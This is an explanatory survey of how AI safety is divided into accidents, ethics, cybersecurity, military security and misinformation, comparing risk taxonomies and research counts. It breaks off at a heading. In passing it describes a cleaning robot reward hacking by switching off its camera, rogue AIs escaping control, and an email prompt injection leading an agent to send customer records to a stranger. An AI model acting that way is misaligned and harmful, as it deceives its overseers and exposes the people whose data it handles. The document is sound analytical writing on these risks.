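# How AI safety is divided: accidents, ethics, cybersecurity, military security, misinformation and election integrity

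## What does AI safety cover, and how did its parts come together?

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). In the broad sense, the term covers all such work, including work on discrimination, hacking, weapons and election interference. In the narrow sense, it means research on aligning highly capable AI (getting it to do what the people behind it want), understanding it and securing it, in order to prevent severe or catastrophic harm. An audit of a hiring program for racial bias counts as AI safety in the broad sense but usually not in the narrow one, so a total of papers, staff or money for "AI safety" is hard to interpret without knowing which sense was used.

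### Five areas, and three ways for harm to arise

| Area | What it deals with | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Harm that nobody intended, through error, badly specified goals or unforeseen conditions | A self-driving car misreads a road layout and crashes |
| Ethics | Discrimination, privacy, accountability and the distribution of AI's harms and benefits, mostly in systems already in use | A hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men because past recruiters did |
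| Cybersecurity | Attacks on AI systems, and attacks that people carry out with them | A criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing email from your bank |
| Military security | AI in weapons, targeting and defence | A drone picks out and strikes a target without an operator's decision |
| Misinformation and election integrity | False or manipulated information and its effects on public debate and voting | A fake recording of a candidate spreads the day before a vote |

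The table sorts work by subject, but researchers also sort it by how the harm comes about. Accident risk is harm from an AI system that nobody intended. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single faulty system or malicious user to blame. One subject, such as elections, can involve all three. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date, that is an accident. If a campaign worker uses AI to fake a recording of a rival, that is misuse. If voters stop believing genuine recordings because fakes are so common, the harm is structural. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, used these three kinds in a 2023 report and added "upstream" harms such as poor labour practices in the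 AI supply chain. Formal taxonomies are much more detailed.

A government or a donor can also treat the areas as a portfolio and divide money, people and attention among them. The division should depend on the marginal return in each area, meaning the good that the next million pounds would do there, which can differ a lot from what the average million has achieved so far. It should also depend on how neglected each area is, meaning how little anyone already spends on it relative to its importance.

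Andrew Critch, who researches AI and human extinction, made an early attempt at this kind of comparison. He scored existing research areas out of ten for how much they help to prevent extinction-level harm and, separately, for how neglected they were, though he called the scores "entirely subjective". Surprisingly, he rated two topics from the ethics side, fairness in machine learning (six) and accountability (eight), as more helpful than a standard topic from the accident side, keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions (one). He gave reliability research a low score because he expected it mainly to speed up the release of products and thought that work in the area seldom involves deep reflection on society and human values.

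### Safety and security

In engineering, safety usually means protection from unintended harm, and security means protection from people trying to cause harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) argues that AI researchers should make the same distinction, and illustrates it with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy connection. To detect accidental damage, she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message using a public formula. Bob recomputes it from the message he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the message.

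Now suppose that an adversary, Eve, controls the connection. She can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Bob won't notice the change. To protect the message from her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Protecting against Eve takes different tools from protecting against noise, and often different specialists, because Eve studies the defence and adapts to it.

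A system can be safe or secure without being both. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a car that drives well in normal conditions but that a hacker can take over remotely, and a medical system that keeps its data secure but gives biased results. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, since a hijacked car may crash.

The test of intent doesn't classify misuse well, though. Lin and colleagues define AI security as a system's resilience against attacks on its own data, algorithms or operations. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite letter and uses it to rob a pensioner has attacked the pensioner, not the chatbot, which worked as designed. A wider definition of AI security includes both attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with them. It covers the fraudster and better fits what governments now do under that name.

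### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The narrow field began with arguments about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), summarises the usual reasoning. As AI systems improve, they will take longer sequences of actions towards goals without supervision. Some systems have already learned goals their designers didn't intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to gather them at people's expense. Bostrom added that the possible outcomes range from very good to catastrophic, and that safety work therefore has to start before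 such systems exist.

Many AI researchers disliked this. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript* that researchers often insisted that talks should deal only with short-term issues.

That same summer, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley offered a way to avoid the quarrel. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), dealt with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They argued that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and grouped the problems by where the design goes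 wrong.

The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If it earns reward only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase (a negative side effect). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Learning to behave well with such limited supervision is the problem of scalable oversight. Finally, the objective may be right but the learning may fail. A robot that experiments with mopping methods should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

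None of these problems has an obvious fix, as the vase example shows. Nobody can list every object the robot shouldn't break, so punishing it for each broken vase isn't enough. A designer could instead penalise change in general, by subtracting from the robot's reward the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. This avoids penalising the robot for changes that would have happened anyway, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

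The paper expressed strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but excluded these topics as a different class of problem. In a Google blog post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented the paper as a move from hypothetical discussion to real machine learning research.

David Krueger, a longtime member of the community that worries about extinction, recalls a more strategic motive. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that the community adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015, in his view to win legitimacy for its concerns by widening them to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The phrase became broad enough that some researchers then coined "AI existential safety" to name their original subject. Krueger is recalling motives years later, and the authors' stated reasons were different,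 but both accounts can be true.

### Misuse gets its own report

The accident agenda assumed that nobody intended harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published that February, instead examined the intentional use of AI for ends that are harmful from the victim's point of view. It distinguished this subject from AI safety, which it described as dealing with unintended harm. Two of its 26 authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier, where specialists in drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met with AI safety researchers.

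It divides threats into three domains. Digital security covers hacking and online fraud, physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, and political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. These correspond roughly to today's work on cybersecurity, military AI (in part) and misinformation.

The main mechanism Brundage and colleagues describe is that AI can do the skilled labour an attack requires, so more people can carry it out and aim it at more victims. Before AI, an attacker who wanted to trick people by email had to choose between scale and quality. Sending one message to a million addresses takes little work, but few people fall for it. A message that draws on one victim's life and contacts (spear phishing) works much better but takes hours of skilled labour. If AI does that labour, the attacker can have both. Brundage and colleagues also expected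 attacks that people could never manage by hand, such as a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, and attacks on the weak points of the defenders' own AI systems.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases where a person or organisation intends to undermine someone's security. It left out mass unemployment, competition in which rival developers cut corners on safety, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act so fast, though it called such threats "real, important, and urgent". By 2018 there was a research agenda for accidents and a founding report on misuse, but neither covered structural risk.

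### Ethics grows up separately

Research on fairness developed alongside this, but it involved different people and started with evidence from systems already in use. In 2018, the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (now called FAccT) published a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of accuracy disparities in commercial programs that classify faces by gender. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) count that study among the founding works of AI ethics, along with research on discrimination in internet search and a 2019 finding that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care.

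According to Roytburg and Miller, when an AI system fails, safety researchers suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers suspect a social system whose past inequities the software has encoded and spread. Ethics researchers propose participation in design, regulation and legal accountability as remedies, and safety researchers propose technical guarantees.

The two groups met at different venues. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that AI safety still had no independent conference and relied on workshops at the large machine learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller later measured the separation by mapping co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same category. Their keyword method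 doesn't capture friendships, shared funders or mutual reading, but it does show that few people worked together across the two fields.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety side as an "epistemic community", a group with common assumptions about which problems matter and what counts as knowledge about them. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, the study found that researchers on alignment, interpretability, evaluation and governance shared methods, a commitment to long-term and catastrophic risk, and overlapping funding sources. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote its finding that practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Ahmed and colleagues also observed that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

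### 2023: governments adopt the word

AI safety drew public attention soon after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to ask AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement.

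In November the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and used "safety" in a very broad sense. Fearnley and Habli report that the summit's discussion paper named three categories: misuse, loss of control, and societal harms. The last category covered bias, fairness and disruption to labour markets. The new UK AI Safety Institute had an equally broad remit, which included a system's influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

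Putting everything under the word "safety" was good diplomacy, but it drew complaints from opposite directions. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, said that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, in Tech Policy Press, objected that governments that treat bad housing or employment decisions as a safety matter tend to respond with standards and reporting requirements, and may leave alone the surveillance and the weak position of workers that make AI profitable.

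### The institutes change their names

The broad official usage lasted little more than a year. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

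In the same release Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier remit, which named biased outputs and discrimination. eWeek called the new position a significant departure. If Hogarth is right about the practice, bias had been more prominent in the institute's documents than in its daily work, and the change made the documents match the work. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected on other grounds in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It saw a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, and argued that the most advanced models have security weaknesses that make them dangerous in those settings.

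The government remained concerned about accidents after renaming the institute. Ten days later, Kyle warned in a written statement to Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and called the institute critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The British government therefore treats a model escaping its operators' control as a security problem, whereas Lin and colleagues would class it as a safety problem because it involves no human adversary.

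The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its tasks. CAISI would be the main government contact for AI companies, make voluntary testing agreements with them, and evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess AI from rival countries, including the chance of hidden backdoors, and resist what the department called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick did not list subjects to abandon, but he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and discrimination does not appear in the task list.

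Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the announcement. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie gave the group's view that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name with support from both parties. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw the change of name as a pivot away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, towards speed and global competition. The task list partly supports both views, because it keeps testing for weapons and hacking risks but adds a duty to promote the industry whose products the centre tests. Krueger blames the move away from the word "safety" partly on politics, arguing that opponents had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and that some people switched to "security" as a result.

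The narrower meaning persisted into 2026, when Silva and Oduro wrote that the definition of safety guiding developers, government institutes and research non-profits centred on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and loss of control. Most of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish had no trigger for discriminatory harm, and the two exceptions they found were NVIDIA's and Cohere's.

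### Any harm, or only some kinds?

Whether this narrowing was a mistake is partly a philosophical question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a view they call the Safety Conception, that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They contrast it with two rivals. The Catastrophic Conception is that the field deals mainly or only with catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception is that the field is the part of harm prevention that uses safety engineering methods, such as hazard identification and risk analysis.

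They ask which definition would be most useful and judge each by two standards. One is whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together. The Catastrophic Conception does badly on this standard because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as much as to large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception fails too, because it leaves out the theoretical arguments about power-seeking machines that the field began with.

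The other standard is whether a definition helps to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a definition limited to catastrophic risks lowers the priority of other useful projects before anyone has looked at their merits, and keeps people who know about present harms out of policy discussions. It may also let companies talk about safety while they resist regulation. They conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on both kinds of harm should appear at the same conferences.

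One worry is that work on catastrophe would then lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. A field that ranks projects by merit would still put this work first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not rank first. This is a good reply as long as people can judge the merits. But in making their own case, they also observe that researchers can do and assess technical work much more easily on systems that exist. A committee that compares a bias audit with a study of future loss of control will have measurements for the audit and arguments for the study, and it may well prefer the audit even when the arguments are sound. A protected field for catastrophic risk can be a reasonable defence against that preference.

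Critch takes a related position, but he is happy for "AI safety" to cover everything from cars to superintelligence, as a broad principle around which people can form alliances. He wants a separate name, "existential safety", for the extreme case, so that it gets direct attention instead of being discussed alongside self-driving cars. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this too, and say their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label.

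Fearnley and Habli don't take a side on the right definition, but they describe the drawbacks of a broad one more fully. They start from traditional safety science, which asks whether a system poses an unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Compared with those harms, discrimination, human extinction and damage to users' mood from chatbots and social media are all recent additions. The expansion has helped engineers to consider how different risks interact, and it obliges developers to specify which harms they mean. It can also overload the field, and they quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. A vague concept also makes it easier to pass off general improvements in a model as progress on safety, so both the narrow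 and the broad definition have been criticised for giving companies cover.

Even the Safety Conception doesn't cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, justice for people a system has already harmed, and a person's claim to an explanation of a decision for its own sake. A funder who supports only harm prevention, however broadly defined, would have no reason to pay for work on these questions.

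## How do the main classifications divide the risks?

Some classifications of AI risk sort by cause, such as whether anyone meant to do harm, and others sort by the type of harm, such as discrimination or lost jobs. Four schemes cover most of the range: the division into accident, misuse and structure; a list of four causes of catastrophe; the International AI Safety Report; and a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). None of them divides risks into accidents, ethics, cybersecurity, military security and misinformation, so their figures can rarely be converted into figures for those areas.

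### Sorting by cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk to the two usual categories, accident and misuse. They objected that both older categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who misused the technology. Proposed remedies then target that step too, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders.

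Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would happen to a risk if one person had behaved differently. If the risk would fall a lot because a criminal lost access to a tool or an engineer took more care, the misuse or accident perspective works well. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. Their example is the railways of 1914, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. On one prominent view of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it.

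Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden submarines and missiles easier to find, a government that only wanted to defend itself could feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would then raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Structural pressure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting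 the project. The crash therefore belongs in both the accident and structural categories.

The three categories therefore overlap by design. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some structural risks are also accident or misuse risks, while others are neither. Researchers could reserve the label "structural" for cases where structural causes matter most, but according to the post, the category would then have vague boundaries.

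Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. When a company has released a product, "accident" sounds to him like assigning blame, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

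Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also sort by cause but divide the ground differently. They deal only with harm on the scale of, say, an engineered pandemic, and list four sources of it:

- **Malicious use:** misuse on a catastrophic scale.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.
- **Organisational risks:** human error and complex systems lead to a disaster at an organisation that builds or runs AI.
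- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of a highly capable system that pursues goals of its own.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class the last two as accidents. Separating them is useful because the remedies differ. A careless laboratory needs a better safety culture and outside audits, but a system with the wrong goals could escape even from a careful laboratory. "AI race", however, covers less than "structure". It has no obvious place for changes in the labour market that result from millions of employers each making a sensible purchase.

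*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into three categories, which contain eight sections. It is the second edition of a report that governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Malicious use covers criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, for instance whether people who rely on AI get worse at thinking critically. The three categories group risks by cause, but most of the sections inside them are defined by subject or harm.

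Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that result from widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. This is different from "structural" risk. They treat competition between developers mostly as an obstacle to managing risks, and discuss it in a separate chapter. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a danger of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might pose a systemic risk under the Act, whereas Bengio and colleagues would classify the same danger as malicious use.

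### Sorting causes and harms separately

The most ambitious scheme is *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The team wanted to clear up confusion caused by writers using one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The team found that some frameworks described causes and others described harms, and that categories for one did not fit the other. They therefore built two taxonomies and tried to classify every risk under both.

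The causal taxonomy classifies harms by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after people began to use the system. Each of these three categories also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

| Question | Share of the risks |
|---|---|
| Who? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
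| When? | After deployment 62%, before 13%, other 25% |

The most common combination, at 18% of the risks, is a human intentionally causing harm with a deployed system. The second most common, at 14%, is a deployed AI system causing harm unintentionally. These are the textbook forms of misuse and accident, but together they make up only about a third of the risks.

The MIT database's question about intent can mislead readers who know the older schemes. Slattery and colleagues count a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including an AI system's own goal. In the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, they coded 51% of the risks as an AI acting intentionally and only 6% as an AI acting unintentionally. Zwetsloot and Dafoe class the same scenario as an accident, Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, and Hendrycks and colleagues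 give it its own category. A comparison of "intentional" and "accidental" risks in the MIT database would therefore put much of the classic work on superintelligence on the intentional side.

The domain taxonomy sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains:

- **Discrimination and toxicity:** unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups.
- **Privacy and security:** loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems.
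- **Misinformation:** false or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem.
- **Malicious actors and misuse:** disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.
- **Human-computer interaction:** overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency.
- **Socioeconomic and environmental harm:** concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competition between developers or states; governance failure; environmental harm.
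- **AI system safety, failures and limitations:** AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from many AI systems interacting.

The MIT team started this list from a taxonomy of language model risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, had presented in 2022 at FAccT, the main AI ethics conference. The taxonomy's six areas became, with changes, the first six domains. When the team tried to fit the risks it had collected into the original taxonomy, the risks that most often didn't fit were failures of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition and weak governance. The team added the seventh domain because this leading taxonomy from the ethics side had no proper place for most of what safety researchers in the narrow sense work on.

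The resulting list mixes harms with other kinds of items. Discrimination is a harm, "malicious actors" are people who cause harm, and a lack of transparency is a condition that makes other harms more likely. Many of the overlaps come from this mixture.

### How many frameworks mention each risk

The repository has grown quickly. Its first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Of those frameworks, 76% mentioned failures of AI systems and 44% mentioned misinformation. The average framework covered 34% of the subdomains.

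In their latest figures, from March 2026, Slattery and colleagues report that two domains each appear in more than 75% of frameworks: AI system safety, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Risks from interacting AI systems appear in 7%, and AI welfare in 3% (two documents). The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains (the range is 1 to 20). That is about the same share as in 2024, so the 31 newer frameworks have done little to broaden typical coverage.

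The 2024 figure for misinformation, 44%, is low partly because Slattery and colleagues put each risk only in its most relevant category, and deliberate disinformation has its own subdomain under malicious actors. A framework that discusses only propaganda campaigns could therefore count towards malicious actors and not towards misinformation. The 44% thus underestimates how many frameworks cover false information.

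The figures also depend on which documents the team included. It excluded frameworks that cover only one kind of risk, one sector or one country, and anything not in English. This is sensible for a general database, but it rules out a detailed taxonomy of election interference or battlefield AI. The team found 34 of the 74 frameworks through its own search and by following up citations. Experts and others who contacted the team recommended the other 40, so the collection may lean towards work they know.

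The 1,725 risks are also not independent of each other. The team extracted both categories and subcategories, so a framework that lists "privacy risks" and then "leaking sensitive information" can contribute two entries. Three of the frameworks are related papers with Weidinger as first author, and two others have Bernd Wirtz as first author. A topic's total mentions therefore rise when the same researchers publish several versions of a list that includes it.

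The larger limitation, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, is that the repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is. They also had a single reviewer code each risk and haven't tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way, so a gap as small as the one between 42% and 38% deserves little weight. A risk's frequency in the database shows how much attention people classifying AI risks have given it. Judging its importance requires other evidence, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists separate projects in which experts rank the risks and researchers map laws onto them.

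### Five cases in four schemes

The table uses five invented cases to show how the schemes differ. None of the four publications classifies these cases, so the placements are based on each scheme's definitions.

| Case | Accident, misuse or structure | Hendrycks and colleagues | International report 2026 | MIT domain | MIT causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a voter the wrong voting date | Accident | None (too small) | Malfunction: reliability | Misinformation | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
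| A campaign worker phones voters with a rival's cloned voice | Misuse | Malicious use, if the scale is vast | Malicious use: criminal content or influence | Malicious actors, or misinformation | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| A hiring filter ranks women below equally qualified men | Accident, perhaps structure | None (too small) | None (bias is out of scope) | Discrimination | AI or human, unintentional, before or after deployment |
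| An attacker hijacks a company's AI agent | Misuse and accident | Malicious use, if the scale is vast | Malicious use: cyberattacks (a loose fit) | Privacy and security | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| An army's targeting system picks the wrong building from outdated data | Accident, perhaps structure | Organisational risks or AI race, if the scale is vast | Malfunction: reliability, if it uses general-purpose AI; otherwise none | System failures, or weapons under malicious actors | Human or AI, unintentional, after deployment |

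The wrong voting date is the easiest case to classify. Every classification has one clear place for it except the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave it out only because a single confused voter isn't a catastrophe.

The hijacked agent is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and the agent reads them and sends customer records to a stranger. The attacker has misused the agent, but the event also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of an accident, because the company's system behaved in a way that nobody there intended. Bengio and colleagues have a section on cyberattacks, but their summary of it describes AI as the attacker's tool for finding flaws in software and writing malicious code, whereas here AI is the target. The MIT scheme handles this case best because it has separate subdomains for attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with them.

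Two schemes leave out the hiring filter, for different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider its harm too small, although a filter that millions of employers used could do a great deal of damage. Bengio and colleagues leave it out because of its subject. The 2025 edition of their report covered bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright, but for 2026 they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, partly to complement a new United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. A minister who compared the contents pages of the two editions could easily think, wrongly, that they had concluded bias was less serious, and a funder who used the 2026 edition as a checklist would find no entry for bias.

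### Causes for engineers, harms for regulators

The chatbot and the cloned voice can both cause a voter to miss the election, so an election authority has good reason to group them together. It needs to know how many voters received false information and how to reach them with a correction.

An engineer has good reason to separate the two cases. The chatbot's developer can connect it to the official list of voting dates and test its answers. That won't stop the cloned-voice calls, because the voice program did what its user wanted. Stopping them requires limits on whose voice the program will copy, or a way for phone companies to verify callers. Categories by cause therefore generally suit people who build and repair systems. Categories by harm generally suit regulators, because their laws protect people from discrimination or fraud whatever the technical fault was.

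Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design, and that regulators use the causal taxonomy to choose their tools. A regulator could require training where humans cause the risk and set technical standards where AI systems cause it.

The checklist is a good idea, because a design review has to start from possible harms before anyone knows what will go wrong. The advice to regulators is weaker, because the causal labels record how each framework describes a risk. The coders recorded an AI system as the cause in 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination, but people choose the data that a hiring filter learns from, decide to buy it and decide whether to check its rankings. A regulator who took the label literally might write a technical standard and set no rules for the employer.

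### Counting the same thing twice

Overlapping categories do little harm in a discussion, but they cause errors as soon as someone adds up the numbers. Suppose a survey finds 40 research projects on misinformation and 50 on misuse, and 25 of them, such as work on propaganda campaigns, belong to both. The number of separate projects is

40 + 50 − 25 = 65,

and not 90. Nobody can make this correction from the two totals alone, because it requires the size of the overlap.

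Differences in classification can also lead people to count the same funding more than once. If a foundation spends £2 million on software that detects cloned voices in calls to voters, one survey may record the grant under misuse, another under cybersecurity and a third under election integrity. Each survey is correct by its own definitions, but anyone who adds the three together will report £6 million of spending instead of £2 million, and may conclude that the problem needs no more money.

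Counts of incidents have a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a breakdown of incidents from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The percentages are shares of all harm labels, so an incident with three labels counts three times. If 30% of the labels concern reputational harm, for example, the share of incidents that involve it could be much higher.

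The same publication creates a new overlap between two of its categories. "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" are grouped by kind of cause or effect and "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" by the size of the harm, so an arms race that could end in a world war fits both.

Giving each item only one label, as Slattery and colleagues did, prevents double counting but hides part of the work, as with disinformation. Splitting a grant between areas, say half to cybersecurity and half to election integrity, keeps the total correct but makes the shares somewhat arbitrary. The most informative method is to count each project once in the total and publish all its labels. Readers can then see the total funding and how much of it has any connection with elections.

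### Where the schemes put military AI

Military AI fits badly in all four schemes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give it the most attention. They discuss nuclear deterrence and autonomous weapons, and quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would adopt such weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Hendrycks and colleagues include a military arms race in their discussion of the AI race. Both schemes help explain why a state might deploy a weapon that it knows to be unreliable. They are less useful for understanding the routine failures of a system already in service, which would count as accidents or organisational risks, along with failures at a hospital or a software company.

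None of Bengio and colleagues' eight sections is on military AI. They discuss weapons in the section on biological and chemical risks, and states in the one on cyberattacks. Because they cover only general-purpose AI, they also exclude specialised military software, such as a program that only recognises vehicles in drone footage.

The MIT scheme puts lethal autonomous weapons under "malicious actors and misuse", in the same subdomain as computer hacking and chemical weapons. Slattery and colleagues coded 85% of the risks in that subdomain as intentional. If an army lawfully uses a targeting system and hits the wrong building because its data are old, the error would fit better under lack of robustness than under malicious use. But no label there would distinguish it from a fault in a medical device. A researcher who wanted to count work on military accidents would have to read the entries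 one by one, and would still miss the specialist frameworks that the single-sector rule excluded. Some AI laws also exclude military systems, so a regulator's list of risks may not cover these accidents.

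## Which areas get the most research?

The main AI conferences accepted more papers on ethics than on AI safety in the narrow sense for most of this decade, but safety research has grown much faster and overtook ethics in 2025. The most detailed count comes from Silva and Oduro, who classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They counted 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety, which together made up 9.2% of the total.

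Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same six years, but the conferences nearly tripled in size, so ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of accepted papers.

### How the count works

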